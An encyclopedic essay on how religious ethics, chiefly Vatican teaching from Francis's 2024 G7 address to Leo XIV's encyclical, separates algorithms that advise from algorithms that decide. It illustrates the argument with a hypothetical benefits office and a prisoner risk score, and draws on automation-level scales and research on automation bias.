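# Algorithms that advise and algorithms that decide: the line in religious ethics of AI

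## What it means for an algorithm to advise or to decide

Religious ethics of artificial intelligence is religious teaching and scholarship on how people may rightly use machines that sort cases, predict behaviour or hold a conversation. Popes, Protestant denominations, rabbis, Muslim jurists and interfaith groups have contributed to it, most of them in the last ten years. They largely agree that a person may let an algorithm (a procedure, now usually a computer program, that turns data into a result) inform a judgment but should not let it replace the judgment. Pope Francis gave the best-known version of this view in June 2024, when he told the G7 leaders that machines choose and people decide.

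In decision support, an algorithm supplies information, a score or a recommendation to a person who then decides. In decision delegation, the algorithm's output settles the matter, formally or in practice. The distinction is difficult to apply mainly because an institution can move from support to delegation in practice without changing its rules.

### A fraud score in a benefits office

A hypothetical benefits office pays housing support to people on low incomes. Under its regulation, an official decides every claim. The office buys a program that compares each application with past cases of fraud and gives it a score from 0 to 100. One applicant, a warehouse worker on irregular shifts, declares an income that does not match his employer's tax filing, and his application scores 83.

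At first the score only appears beside the file. The official reads the file, finds payslips showing that the employer reported two months' wages as one, and approves the claim. This is decision support, because the program flagged something worth checking and she checked it.

A year later the office redesigns the screen. For any score above 80, the form opens with "refuse" already ticked. The official can agree with one click, but to approve she has to clear the tick, pick a reason from a menu and wait for a supervisor's signature. Over the same year the office loses staff. In a seven-hour day, an official has 21 minutes per file if she receives 20 files, but only two if she receives 210. The payslips are still in the folder, but she rarely has time to open it.

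To clear the backlog, the office then lets a refusal take effect after five working days unless an official objects. Her silence now has the same effect as her signature used to have. Finally, the office drops the waiting period and sends the refusal letter within seconds of the application, without anyone there having seen the file.

The regulation stays the same throughout these changes. While the ticked box is in use, it is literally true that an official decides, and her name is on each refusal. Under the five-day rule, the office's lawyers can argue that an official who could have objected but did not has decided. Even under full automation, they can argue that the director decided every claim at once when she set the cut-off at 80. That argument has some merit, because offices applied fixed income limits long before they had computers, and an income limit also settles cases without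 anyone weighing them individually. But the director can state the reason for an income limit, whereas a score of 83 is a guess about one man based on his resemblance to other people, and she does not know about his payslips.

The warehouse worker was probably harmed most by the fall in review time from 21 minutes to two, which changed neither the regulation nor the program. An official who approves a recommendation without really examining the case is rubber-stamping it, and outsiders have trouble detecting this. If officials accept 99 of every 100 recommended refusals, the program may be excellent and the officials attentive, or the program may be poor and the officials exhausted. To tell which, an auditor would have to know how many recommendations were wrong and how many of those the officials caught.

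### The engineers' scales

Engineers have been grading the steps between advice and control since the 1970s. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed how operators work underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and the ten levels of automation associated with the report have shaped the field since. The American Bureau of Shipping, which sets safety standards for ships, bases its list on Sheridan's levels, and the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) reproduces that list. Its ten steps appear below, alongside the benefits office example.

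| Level | What the computer does | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The official works from the file alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The screen lists pay, pay in part, ask for documents, refuse |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen lists only ask for documents and refuse |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen proposes refusal |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | One click sends the refusal letter |
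| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The letter goes after five days unless an official objects |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Officials receive a daily list of refusals |
| 8 | Informs the person only on request | Officials can look up a refusal if they think to |
| 9 | Informs the person only if the computer so determines | Officials hear only of cases that the program classes as unusual |
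| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Letters go out and officials hear nothing |

Up to level 5, nothing takes effect unless a person acts. From level 6 onward, a decision can take effect without anyone acting. A rule that a person must make or approve the final decision before it takes effect therefore draws its line between levels 5 and 6. Such a rule can miss how much the program settles before the person decides. At level 3 in the table, for example, the program has already removed "pay" from the list of options, yet the scale ranks this among the milder forms of help.

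A bare score has no obvious place on this scale, because it offers the official no options. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens extended the scheme by separating four functions that can each be automated to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The displayed fraud score automates the analysis and leaves the choice to the official. The ticked box also partly automates the choice, and the five-day rule automates carrying it out as well.

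Bureau Veritas, a certification company, made a similar table for ships in 2019, which the National Academies also reprint. In the row labelled "human delegated", the system initiates an action, but a human has the authority to decide and must confirm or reject it. The benefits office fits this row in its ticked-box year. The row correctly states who holds authority, but it doesn't cover whether the human checks the action before confirming it.

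### In the loop and on the loop

Policy documents, including religious ones, mostly use a looser vocabulary. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a law article on military AI in the United States, defines the usual terms. A "human in the loop" takes some direct part in the process, a "human on the loop" oversees a process that otherwise runs by itself, and a human "off" or "out of" the loop is absent from it. "Human in the loop" can also cover the advice stage. The American policy on nuclear weapons that DiNapoli quotes keeps a human in the loop both for the actions critical to informing the President's decision and for those that execute it.

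Writers use "in the loop" and "on the loop" inconsistently. Human Rights Watch, in its 2012 report on armed robots, reserved "in the loop" for weapons that fire only on a human command and used "on the loop" for weapons whose operator can override them. The American Bureau of Shipping applies "human in the loop" to levels 6 and 7. An official who learns of a refusal after the letter has gone out is in the loop by the shipping usage, but barely on the loop by Human Rights Watch's. Readers who find the phrase in a church document therefore have to check which arrangement the writer meant.

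Human Rights Watch also looked beyond the label. It classed some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because it judged the supervision so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. Human oversight, in the broad sense, is any arrangement by which people monitor, correct or stop an algorithmic system. Oversight is substantive only if those people have the time, knowledge and authority to change the result, and sometimes do change it. The official with two minutes per file provides oversight only in the broad sense.

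European guidance also leaves room for human oversight that exists only on paper. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* list three routes to oversight: "human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "human in command". *Human Agency and Oversight*, an online guide to the oversight requirement, defines "in the loop" as the capability for human intervention in every decision. It treats as central a person's right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing when the effects are legal or similarly significant. An official who could intervene but never has the time would still meet this definition, and her click gives the office grounds to say that the processing was not solely automated. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, found hidden ethical assumptions in these phrases and therefore proposed a new scale of human involvement.

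### Automation bias

Lack of time only partly explains why the official follows the tick and leaves the payslips unread. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. In *Automation*, a report for NASA on pilots' aids and similar tools, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In a commission error, a person acts on the machine's wrong advice, either without checking it or despite contrary signs. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, in one of her simulated-flight experiments, students with an imperfect aid missed far more unannounced events than students with no aid.

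In the benefits office, refusing the warehouse worker whose payslips are in the folder is a commission error. Another applicant scores 6. Page four of her file holds a disability certificate that entitles her to a higher payment, but the program looks only for fraud, so it doesn't prompt the official to consider this. The official makes an omission error by paying the standard amount and closing the file. A rule about the final decision does less to prevent this error, because the official did make the final decision and nothing on the screen suggested there was more to decide.

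Skitka grants that automated aids are generally accurate, so relying on them is often sensible. It becomes a fault when contrary evidence is within reach. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experimental literature and concluded that imperfect aids lead people to make both kinds of error. They also found that complacency, a related drop in attention when people have many tasks, affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. If that is right, the office cannot count on experienced officials to be immune.

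### Why it matters who decides

Religious ethics adds a claim about what a moral act is. Most of the traditions hold that only an agent who can understand what he is doing, choose it, and answer for it to other people and to God can perform one. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian on whom Catholic moral thought still draws heavily, counted as properly human only those acts that proceed from a deliberate will. A program that refuses a claim therefore commits no injustice of its own, and if the refusal is unjust, some person must answer for it. The account also requires prudence, the virtue of judging well what to do in a particular case, which Aristotle called phronesis. Rules and scores apply to kinds of people, while a prudent judge must consider this man and his payslips. Aquinas divided the work of prudence into taking counsel, judging that counsel, and commanding the act,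 and he held the command to be the chief of these. He also made docility, the readiness to learn from others, a part of prudence, which helps to explain why religious writers so readily accept algorithms as advisers. The claim about agency does not depend on theology. Radanliev (2026), in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, defines moral agency as a capacity for intentional action grounded in normative understanding and accountability, and concludes that responsibility attaches to those who delegate and design and never to the artefact. A critic can reply that the warehouse worker cares first whether the answer is right, and only then who gave it. The religious writers' best response is that if no person is responsible for a wrong answer, the worker has no one to persuade.

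### How much weight each kind of text carries

The documents that apply these ideas to AI differ greatly in authority, and press reports often run them together as what a religion "says".

An encyclical is a formal letter in which a pope teaches the whole Catholic Church and often addresses everyone else. *Magnifica Humanitas* is the one that bears most directly on AI. Encyclicals rank near the top of a pope's ordinary teaching. They are not automatically infallible, but the Second Vatican Council, a meeting of bishops held from 1962 to 1965, asked Catholics to give such teaching a "religious submission" of mind and will. That duty is strongest on moral principle. The Vatican's doctrinal office conceded in 1990 that church documents have sometimes had deficiencies on practical applications. A Catholic therefore has much more room to dispute whether a particular oversight procedure works than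 to dispute that people must answer for their decisions.

A Vatican department issues a doctrinal note with the pope's approval, usually to explain existing teaching or apply it to a new question. The main one on AI is *Antiqua et Nova*, which two departments issued together in January 2025. It ranks below an encyclical. A papal address, such as the one to the G7, ordinarily ranks lower still, since a pope gives many and fits them to the audience. But the Council named frequent repetition as one sign of how firmly a pope means something, so a phrase from a speech can gain authority when later documents repeat it.

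The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant body in the United States, passed a resolution on AI in 2023. The resolution records the opinion of the delegates who voted that year, and no congregation has to adopt it because local churches govern themselves. It is good evidence of what active members think, but not of what any church will do.

Voluntary pledges apply only to those who sign them and rely on the signatories to keep their word. The first signatories of the Rome Call for AI Ethics, in 2020, included the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican advisory body, and companies such as Microsoft and IBM. Leaders of other religions joined later. The Call has less doctrinal force than anything described above, but unlike an encyclical, it has been signed by companies that build AI systems.

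In Islam and Judaism, which have no office like the pope's, guidance on new questions comes largely as the opinions of jurists. A fatwa is a qualified scholar's answer to a question of Islamic law. Unlike a judge's ruling, it is not binding by itself. Muslims follow it because they trust the scholar, and another scholar may answer differently. Collective opinions from councils such as the International Islamic Fiqh Academy in Jeddah generally count for more than one scholar's. The Jewish counterpart is the responsum, a rabbi's written answer to a legal question, whose influence depends on the author's standing and on whether later authorities accept the reasoning. In the Conservative movement, a committee of 25 rabbis votes on responsa, and six votes are enough to make one a recognised position, so two opposed rulings on the same machine can both be valid.

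## Pope Francis at the G7: machines choose, people decide

On 14 June 2024, Pope Francis became the first pope to address a G7 summit, held that year at Borgo Egnazia in southern Italy. The host, Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni, had invited leaders from other countries to one session, and in remarks that the Italian Government published she put artificial intelligence first among its subjects. Later Vatican documents on AI have repeatedly drawn on Francis's speech.

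Francis brought a long and a short version of the speech and read only the short one. Only the long version, which the Vatican distributed, contains the full reasoning. The original Italian text is Pope Francis (2024), *Uno strumento affascinante e tremendo*. The official English translation, "An exciting and fearsome tool", appears in the Holy See Press Office's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024).

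### A tool that can choose

Francis starts from the familiar point that AI is a tool whose benefits and harms depend on its use. People sharpened flint into knives to cut hides for clothing and also to kill each other. He thinks people make tools out of the same openness that turns them towards each other and towards God, rather than to compensate for some deficiency, so the argument that follows does not depend on hostility to technology.

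Francis then explains why AI differs from a knife. The person holding a knife controls it, and its good use depends on that person alone. AI can adapt to its task by itself and, if designed to, can make choices independent of the user to reach the goal. Francis therefore calls it a *sui generis* tool, one of its own kind. He cites his message for the World Day of Peace, *Artificial Intelligence and Peace* (2023), on this point.

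In the central passage, Francis distinguishes choosing from deciding. He writes that a machine makes a "technical choice" among several possibilities, using either well-defined criteria or statistical inferences. In the benefits office, a program that refused everyone above an income limit would choose by a criterion, and one that refused everyone with a fraud score above 80 would choose by statistical inference. Human beings also choose, but "in their hearts are capable of deciding". In the Bible the heart is the seat of understanding and will as well as feeling, so he is not recommending that people decide by emotion. He adds that deciding demands a practical evaluation, and he connects it with governing, where one person's decision affects many others, and with phronesis, or practical wisdom.

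From this he concludes that decisions must always be left to people, even when they are dramatic or urgent. He also argues that humanity would have no hope for the future if people lost the ability to decide about themselves and their lives, and that human dignity depends on keeping a space for human control over what programs choose. He makes this argument most forcefully about lethal autonomous weapons, which he wants governments to ban.

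The English and Italian texts differ slightly on what this control covers. In the English, Pope Francis calls for "proper human control over the choices" that programs make. In the Italian, he asks for *controllo significativo* (meaningful control) over their *processo di scelta* (process of choosing). A judge who can only accept or reject a result has some control over the choice but none over the process that produced it. The Italian is therefore more demanding, and it is closer to "meaningful human control", a standard phrase in the diplomatic debate on autonomous weapons.

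### The prisoner and the risk score

Francis's main example is software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve the rest of a sentence at home. In his peace message six months earlier, quoted in Exaudi's *World Day of Peace 2024*, he had written that AI systems might in future determine who gets a loan, a job or asylum, and whether a convicted person is likely to reoffend. The software he discussed at the G7 officially only advises the judge.

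The program estimates how likely the prisoner is to commit the same crime again. It uses fixed categories such as the type of offence, behaviour in prison and psychological assessment, and may also have access to data on his private life, including his ethnic origin, education and credit rating. Francis objects that these categories can carry prejudice. The prisoner's ethnic group, or a parking fine he left unpaid years ago, will influence whether he goes home. Francis adds that human beings are always developing and can surprise us, and that a machine cannot take this into account.

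Suppose that 30 of every 100 past prisoners with a certain profile reoffended, so the program gives everyone with that profile a score of 30. One prisoner with this profile has a mother who has offered him a room and a former employer who will take him back, but the program's categories cover neither fact. A judge who sees the score, reads his file and asks about the room and the job is treating the score as advice. If another judge habitually refuses anyone who scores above 25, the program has in effect decided his case, even though she signs the order and is free to decide otherwise.

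Francis describes her situation when he warns that such a method "sometimes risks de facto delegating to a machine the last word". The delegation is "de facto" because the software is still officially advisory. He doesn't say exactly when it happens, but his introduction to the example suggests an answer. People who get a specific solution from a program, he writes, are almost irresistibly tempted to draw general conclusions from it, even about human nature, partly because they subconsciously assume that the results of calculation are certain and universal. On this reading, the judge gives up the last word when she takes the 30, a fact about a profile, as a fact about the man. This is close to automation bias, but a judge could make the mistake Francis describes even with a perfectly accurate score and plenty of time.

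Of the two objections to the software, the one about prejudice is weaker. Designers could partly answer it by removing ethnic origin, credit ratings and parking fines from the software's inputs, although other categories may stand in for them. Francis also gives no reason to think that a judge without the software would be less prejudiced, and police officers and judges produced much of the record such programs learn from.

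The claim about surprise is weak if it is about forecasting. A score of 30 already allows for surprises, since it implies that 70 of the 100 will not reoffend. It can't identify which 70, but the judge can't do so reliably either. The claim is stronger if it is about what a judge does besides forecasting. She can give the man a chance, with conditions, and that chance may change how he behaves. Francis asked that algorithms not exclude compassion, mercy, forgiveness or the hope that people can change, in words that the Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025) later quoted. A judge can grant home confinement in that hope without believing that the man is unlikely to reoffend.

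### What the program can see

Francis explains an algorithm with a small rule: if X is greater than Y, multiply them; otherwise, divide X by Y. He says that algorithms are neither objective nor neutral, and that because they rely on algebra they can examine only what someone has expressed in numbers. Even this small rule reflects choices, since somebody decided when to multiply, when to divide, and what X and Y would measure. He later extends the point to all technology, which he says always arranges power by enabling some people to act and preventing others. In the prison example, an agency or a software company decided that a credit rating was relevant to a prisoner's release, and the prisoner had no say in that decision.

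Francis's claim about numbers is literally true of computers, but it proves less than it seems to. A letter from the prisoner's mother becomes numbers once someone scans it, and current programs work on text, speech and images. He describes the problem better when he says, more carefully, that AI may confine our view of the world to "predetermined categories". A program with only five fields cannot register the employer's offer, which a program that reads the whole file can. If missing facts were the only reason machines fell short of deciding, they would come closer to it as software improved.

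His account of generative AI has a similar weakness. He says it repackages existing information and develops no new analyses or concepts, a claim that was disputable in 2024 and fits today's systems badly. His successor, Leo XIV, was more cautious, warning in *Magnifica humanitas* (2026) that any statement about AI risks becoming outdated quickly. The case for leaving decisions to people therefore needs a basis other than machines' current limits.

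### A difference in kind or a definition?

A critic can say that the distinction between choosing and deciding is circular. If deciding is by definition something that happens in a human heart, then machines cannot decide, whatever they do. But then a rule that machines must not decide forbids nothing. The rule makes sense only if it means that people must not let a machine's choice stand in matters they should decide themselves, and that requires some account of which matters those are. A program that times traffic lights makes thousands of choices a day, and few people want an official to weigh each one. Francis mentions people's own lives, government, a prisoner's future and killing, but he gives no general test for which matters people must decide.

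Francis's explanation of the word "decision" adds little. The official English calls it "a more strategic element of a choice", which makes deciding a part of choosing. The Italian reads more naturally as something more strategic than a choice. Either way, being more strategic is a matter of degree, and chess programs already plan further ahead than any person. Any difference in kind between choosing and deciding has to come from the practical evaluation and the wisdom.

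In the *Summa Theologiae*, Thomas Aquinas denied that animals choose at all. When bees or spiders behave cleverly, he wrote, the intelligence belongs to whoever ordered their movements, as with a clock. Francis, by contrast, allows that machines choose and reserves only deciding for people. This acknowledges that modern AI, unlike a clock, picks among options in ways its makers did not spell out. But it also makes his argument depend on a distinction between two words that most speakers use interchangeably. Francis himself does not keep to this distinction when he says that no machine should ever "choose" to take a human life, although he has just said that machines choose.

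The strongest defence of the distinction is that deciding includes setting the ends and answering for the result. Suppose the program's score of 30 is exactly right. The judge still has to settle whether a 30 per cent risk is acceptable for the sake of the man's return to work and family. More data would make the score more precise but would not show whether the risk is too high. Someone has to make that judgment, justify it to the prisoner and his neighbours, and take the blame if he reoffends. This would be true even if the program forecast perfectly, so the defence does not depend on the current limits of the technology. Later Vatican texts support both parts of it. The Vatican's 2025 note says that AI systems ultimately pursue goals people have assigned to them, and Leo XIV adds in his encyclical that they do not judge good and evil or bear responsibility for consequences. A sceptic would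 have to argue that a machine can answer for what it does, which is much harder to show than that it forecasts well.

But this defence permits more automation than Francis wants. A parliament could pass a law that releases every prisoner who scores 25 or below and keeps the rest in prison. Elected people would have set the end, a minister would answer for it, and the program would settle every case. That would be enough if deciding meant only setting ends and answering for results. Francis's appeal to phronesis rules it out, because practical wisdom includes noticing that a particular man is an exception the lawmakers did not foresee. Without that appeal, his argument shows only that people must be responsible for the system, which could still be fully automatic.

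Francis himself also complicates the defence. He writes that neither the users nor the original programmers will fully control the good use of advanced AI, and that programs will probably soon communicate directly with each other to improve their performance. If he is right, the people who set the ends will not fully control how a program pursues them, yet he makes human dignity depend on human control. He doesn't reconcile these two claims. Together they may be a reason to keep the most advanced systems away from matters that call for a decision, but he does not draw that inference.

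### Is it enough to be last?

The long text asks a person to do more than come last in the process, but it does not give instructions for doing so. Practical evaluation, wisdom and meaningful control are demanding standards, and "de facto" shows that Francis knew a human signature could be a mere formality. Yet he does not say how long a judge should spend on a file, whether she must give reasons when she follows the program, whether she should be able to overrule it without justifying herself to a superior, or whether the prisoner may appeal.

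In the year when the benefits official only ticks boxes, she satisfies the rule that a person must decide but not the requirement of practical evaluation. Francis's text therefore gives a reason to condemn the arrangement but no way for an auditor to detect it. His notes cite papal and other church texts and a few philosophers and media theorists, but no study of whether judges correct the risk scores they see.

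His argument from hope doesn't fill this gap. He fears a future in which people can no longer decide "about themselves and their lives". This fear applies to a patient choosing a treatment or a worker choosing a trade. It applies less well to the prisoner, who does not decide his own case even when the judge is human. A defender could reply that the prisoner, like the warehouse worker, at least needs someone to persuade, but that is not the argument Francis makes.

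### What the leaders heard

The Holy See Press Office (2024) published a working transcript of the spoken version, and the cuts bear on how demanding the rule is.

| Point | Distributed text | Read aloud |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a tool of its own kind | Yes | Yes |
| AI, unlike a knife, can make choices independent of its user | Yes | No |
| Machines make technical choices, while people can decide in their hearts | Yes | Yes |
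| Deciding requires practical evaluation and wisdom | Yes | No |
| The decision must remain with people, with meaningful human control | Yes | Yes |
| Governments should ban lethal autonomous weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody will fully control the good use of advanced AI | Yes | No |
| Risk scores may give a machine the last word on a prisoner | Yes | No |
| Algorithms are neither objective nor neutral | Yes | No |
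| No innovation is neutral | Yes | Yes, twice |
| AI may limit our view of the world to what numbers can express | Yes | Yes |

The leaders in the room therefore heard that the decision must remain with people, but they did not hear what deciding requires or the example of how a judge can stop deciding. The word *significativo* was almost the only sign that having a person present might not be enough.

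Not all the reports made clear that the Pope delivered only part of his written text. Catholic News Service's *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7* (2024) explained that speakers had time limits and that the full text entered the official record, and it attributed the prison example to "his text". Fontana (2024), a Catholic commentator who called the speech a missed opportunity in *Il papa al G7, un'occasione persa*, also noted that it was shorter than the text in circulation. But Tulloch's *Pope to G7*, a report for the Vatican's own news service, presented both phronesis and the risk scores as things the Pope had said to the summit.

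The leaders' public response was polite and brief. According to ANSA's *Meloni al Papa, le sue parole sono d'ispirazione per tutti* (2024), Meloni called the Pope's words a source of inspiration for everyone present and thanked him for staying to hear the other leaders. She then asked the press to leave because the rest of the session was closed, so reporters could not hear whether any leader questioned the line between choosing and deciding.

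The Vatican has since treated the distributed text as the speech. Its 2025 note quotes a sentence that Francis did not read aloud, in which he asks people to make AI a bulwark against the "technocratic paradigm", his name for the habit of treating every problem as one that technology and efficiency can solve. The note also quotes the central passage on the machine's technical choice and the human heart, but leaves out the sentences on practical evaluation and wisdom that come next. Francis had concluded from this passage that people must keep the decision, whereas the note concludes that those who use AI for a task and follow its results are ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated. By that reasoning, a judge who has already handed the decision to a machine must still answer for the outcome.

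In his encyclical, Leo XIV does not attempt a full treatment of AI because, he says, authoritative contributions already exist, and a note lists the G7 address among them. He describes the danger in Francis's prison example on a larger scale when he warns against entrusting an algorithm "in practice" with the power to select who is worthy, while no one bears responsibility for the judgment.

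## Vatican teaching since 2025: who must answer for a decision

At the G7, Francis wanted the decision itself to stay with a person. The Vatican has not withdrawn that rule, but since 2025 it has put more weight on a wider demand, that someone identifiable answer for each step that leads to a result, from the design of a program to the letter an applicant receives. This change began with *Antiqua et nova*, the doctrinal note of January 2025, and went further in *Magnifica humanitas*, the encyclical that Leo XIV signed on 15 May 2026 and published ten days later. He has returned to the subject in speeches since August. The sign § marks paragraph numbers in the two documents.

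### Only a person can answer

The Vatican note *Antiqua et Nova* holds that only a human being, not a machine, is truly a moral agent, meaning someone who decides freely and accepts the consequences (§39). It also says that only a human being can follow the voice of conscience, discern with prudence and seek the good that is possible in a given situation.

Much of the later argument relies on the words about accepting consequences. If a fraud program refuses honest applicants, its owner can switch it off, but the program will not have made amends to anyone. An official who refused them can apologise, reopen the files or lose her job.

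*Antiqua et Nova* uses the word "decision" inconsistently. It adopts Francis's distinction between choosing and deciding, yet §30 describes AI as "making decisions based on quantitative data and computational logic". It also makes two claims of different strength about morality. According to §32, AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", which leaves room for a later system that can. The claim in §39 has no such time limit. An argument that the line between people and machines will hold for future systems therefore has to rely on §39.

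### Responsibility from designer to user

Since only people can bear responsibility, the departments conclude in §44 that it is crucial to identify and define who bears it, particularly for systems that learn and correct themselves. This is difficult because often nobody can say how a large neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) reached its answer, and its effects may become clear only in the medium to long term. The departments therefore want "the human decision-makers" to bear ultimate responsibility for decisions made using AI, with accountability for its use at each stage of the process.

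Most of what went wrong for the warehouse worker happened before the official at the benefits office clicked. An inspector who applies only the rule that a person must decide will check the last click and find that an official made it. An inspector who wants an answer at each stage would also ask the contractor which past cases it used to build the score, and whether they included honest workers with irregular pay. She would ask the director why the cut-off is 80, the designer why the form opens with "refuse" ticked, and the manager why each file gets two minutes.

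The phrase "human decision-makers" is harder to apply. It could mean the official, whose name is on the refusal but who has less power over the arrangement than anyone else the inspector would question. In §46 the departments suggest a fairer distribution, in which responsibility starts with those who develop, produce, manage and oversee a system, and its users share it. They also say that whoever delegates power must answer for it. This applies more to the office than to the official, who delegated nothing, because her employer bought the program and wrote the procedure.

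Spreading responsibility over many people can leave it with nobody, as each points to the next. The departments therefore want to define in advance who answers for what and to hold organisations liable as well. In §46 they call for regulation that keeps all legal entities accountable for the use of AI and all its consequences. One conscientious overseer could never be enough because, as they observe in §53, no single individual can exercise complete oversight over the vast datasets these systems use. Even an official with all day for one file could not discover from it that the program had learned from bad examples.

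Under §47, keeping good records does not amount to responsibility. The section borrows a definition of responsibility as care for others, "which is more than simply accounting for results achieved". A manager who can prove that her staff processed 210 files a day has accounted for a result, but she has not shown that anyone looked after the 210 applicants.

### Which decisions may never be delegated

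The departments do not apply one rule to all delegation. Their wording hardens or softens with the subject.

| Paragraph | Subject | What the departments write |
|---|---|---|
| §46 | Decisions in general | Users should be careful not to become overly dependent on AI |
| §70 | Work | AI should assist, not replace, human judgment |
| §94 | Scoring people on their behaviour, characteristics or history | We should be cautious about delegating judgments |
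| §75 | Choosing who gets treatment mainly by cost or efficiency | This must be rejected |
| §74 | Treating patients | Decisions should never be delegated to AI |

The warning about over-dependence is the broadest and the weakest. The departments support it by citing society's already high reliance on technology, so it concerns a general habit. They do not mention the person who follows a wrong recommendation despite the evidence in front of him, or indicate how much dependence is too much.

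The sentence in §70 is the neatest statement of the distinction between advising and deciding, but it appears in a paragraph on employment, right after a quotation about technology replacing human work. Quoting it as a general rule for courts or benefits offices extends it beyond that context, although nothing else in the note rules this out.

The absolute rule in §74 concerns medicine, though the Holy See is equally firm about weapons that select their own targets. The departments base the medical rule on the nature of the profession. Responsibility for patients is central to it, so doctors must use all their skill and intelligence when making choices for them. The departments also object in §73 because a patient left to deal with a machine loses a human relationship and may become lonelier. Both reasons apply even if the machine makes no mistakes.

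Some insulin pumps read a sensor and adjust a diabetic patient's dose every few minutes without asking anyone. If each dose is a treatment decision, a literal reading of §74 forbids these pumps, which the departments can hardly have meant. The obvious alternative is to count the choice of the pump and its target range as the treatment decision. But then a hospital could claim to have made all its treatment decisions when it bought a program to rank patients, just as the benefits director could claim to have decided every claim when she chose 80. The note's references to informed consent and to choices about the patients entrusted to a particular professional help distinguish these cases. A doctor chose the pump for a particular patient, who agreed to it and can ask to come off it, whereas nobody chose the ranking program for any particular patient.

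It is also odd that the rule for patients is "never" while the rule for people facing an automated score is only to be "cautious", since a refusal of housing support can do more damage than many prescriptions. The softer word comes from Francis's peace message, which the departments quote in §94. But in the same quotation he rules out letting algorithms limit respect for human dignity or exclude the hope that people can change. The teaching therefore urges caution about the method and prohibits some of its effects, and an office that delegates has to show that it avoids those effects.

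### What the encyclical adds

Leo XIV built on this work. A footnote in Chapter Three of the encyclical lists church contributions on AI, starting with *Antiqua et nova*. In §§98–99 he repeats that document's premise that AI has no conscience and bears no responsibility. His reason is that such systems have no body and no experiences, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know "from within" what responsibility means. The departments had used this point mainly to distinguish human from artificial intelligence. Here it seems to be a claim about what it takes to answer to somebody. A person who has wronged the warehouse worker can grasp what losing a home is like, and that understanding is part of what the worker wants from anyone who answers to him.

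The larger change comes in §§101–105, where Leo turns to everyday administration. He names important and sensitive decisions about employment, credit, access to public services and even a person's reputation. Delegating these decisions is now a moral problem in itself, as it already was in hospitals. Reputation is the least familiar of the four because it often involves no formal decision. For example, a platform's software may label a teacher's account as abusive, and her colleagues may see the label before anyone has read what she wrote.

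Leo warns that systems which present themselves as neutral reflect and reinforce the stereotypes or ideological bias of the people who build them. This adds to Francis's remark that algorithms are not neutral, since the appearance of neutrality does harm of its own. An applicant who thinks an official dislikes him can say so, but it is harder to accuse a numerical score of bias. Leo also objects to opacity, which the departments had treated in §44 mainly as an obstacle to finding who was at fault. Opacity also prevents the person affected from knowing whether there was a fault at all.

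When he presented the encyclical on 25 May, Leo XIV warned of algorithms that block people's access to healthcare and employment (*Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, 2026).

### "Fully" and "in practice"

How much automation Leo rules out in §§102–103 depends on two phrases, "fully delegated" and "in practice". He writes that the sensitive decisions he has listed risk being "fully delegated" to automated systems, which "do not know compassion, mercy, forgiveness" and can create new forms of exclusion. He then condemns entrusting an algorithm "in practice" with the power to select who is worthy, without anyone bearing responsibility for that judgment. *Pope Leo XIV's encyclical demands AI be disarmed from power and war*, a trade-press report from PPC Land, presents both passages as being about algorithmic exclusion.

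A bank could read "fully" as allowing it to partly delegate credit decisions, since Leo could have left the word out if he objected to all such delegation. On this reading, the bank may let a program settle routine applications while people handle the rest, or let it make an initial decision that someone must confirm. The rest of Leo's teaching gives this reading some support, because he doesn't treat automation as wrong in itself and expects people to guide it.

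But the sentence describes a danger without granting permission. A doctor who warns that a patient risks becoming fully dependent on painkillers has not approved of partial dependence. From the word "fully," the bank can learn what Leo fears most, but not what he thinks of the arrangements in between.

The phrase "in practice" rules out one of the bank's two options. A system that openly decides by itself could be described without it, so the phrase covers cases where an office's practice differs from its rules, as Francis's "de facto" does in the example of the prisoner. A loan officer who confirms every rejection without reading the file formally makes the decision, but the algorithm has the power to select. So the presence of a human approver does not settle whether a decision has been fully delegated. In this sense, the benefits office had fully delegated its refusals by the time officials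 were clicking through a ticked box, well before it removed them from the process.

The clause about responsibility is harder to interpret because the English allows two readings. Leo may be condemning the combination of an algorithm that selects and the absence of anyone who answers for it. A bank could then correct the wrong by naming a director who answers for every automated rejection. Or he may think that handing the selection to an algorithm is itself what leaves nobody responsible, so naming a director afterwards would change little.

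Leo's objection, given alongside "fully delegated", that the systems know no mercy helps to choose between the two readings. A director who answers for 40,000 rejections a year shows no mercy to any particular applicant. If mercy matters, someone must be able to look at the warehouse worker's payslips and make an exception. That requires more than accountability at the top but less than a fresh human judgment in every case. An income limit has no mercy either, and Leo does not condemn them. What usually makes a fixed limit tolerable is that someone has the power to waive it for hardship and the applicant knows whom to ask.

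On this evidence, the encyclical leaves some partial delegation open, and it matters which part a program takes. Suppose the benefits office pays low-scoring claims automatically and sends all the others to officials. Of the 210 files that used to reach each official daily, perhaps 180 are straightforward payments. She now has 14 minutes for each of the remaining 30 files, instead of two. Because the program can approve claims but not refuse them, it excludes almost no one, and it gives the official time to do what Leo wants from her. The applicant who scored 6 and had a disability certificate on page four would still receive too little, so she would need a way to ask for a review. Even so, this arrangement is far closer to what Leo describes than one in which the program refuses claims and a person may object.

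### Justify, monitor, correct, remedy

In §105 Leo says that accountability requires identifying who must justify a decision, who must monitor the system, who must correct it and who must remedy the harm. *Antiqua et nova* had asked for accountability at each stage without listing what an accountable person has to do. Leo's list is specific enough for an office to assign each duty.

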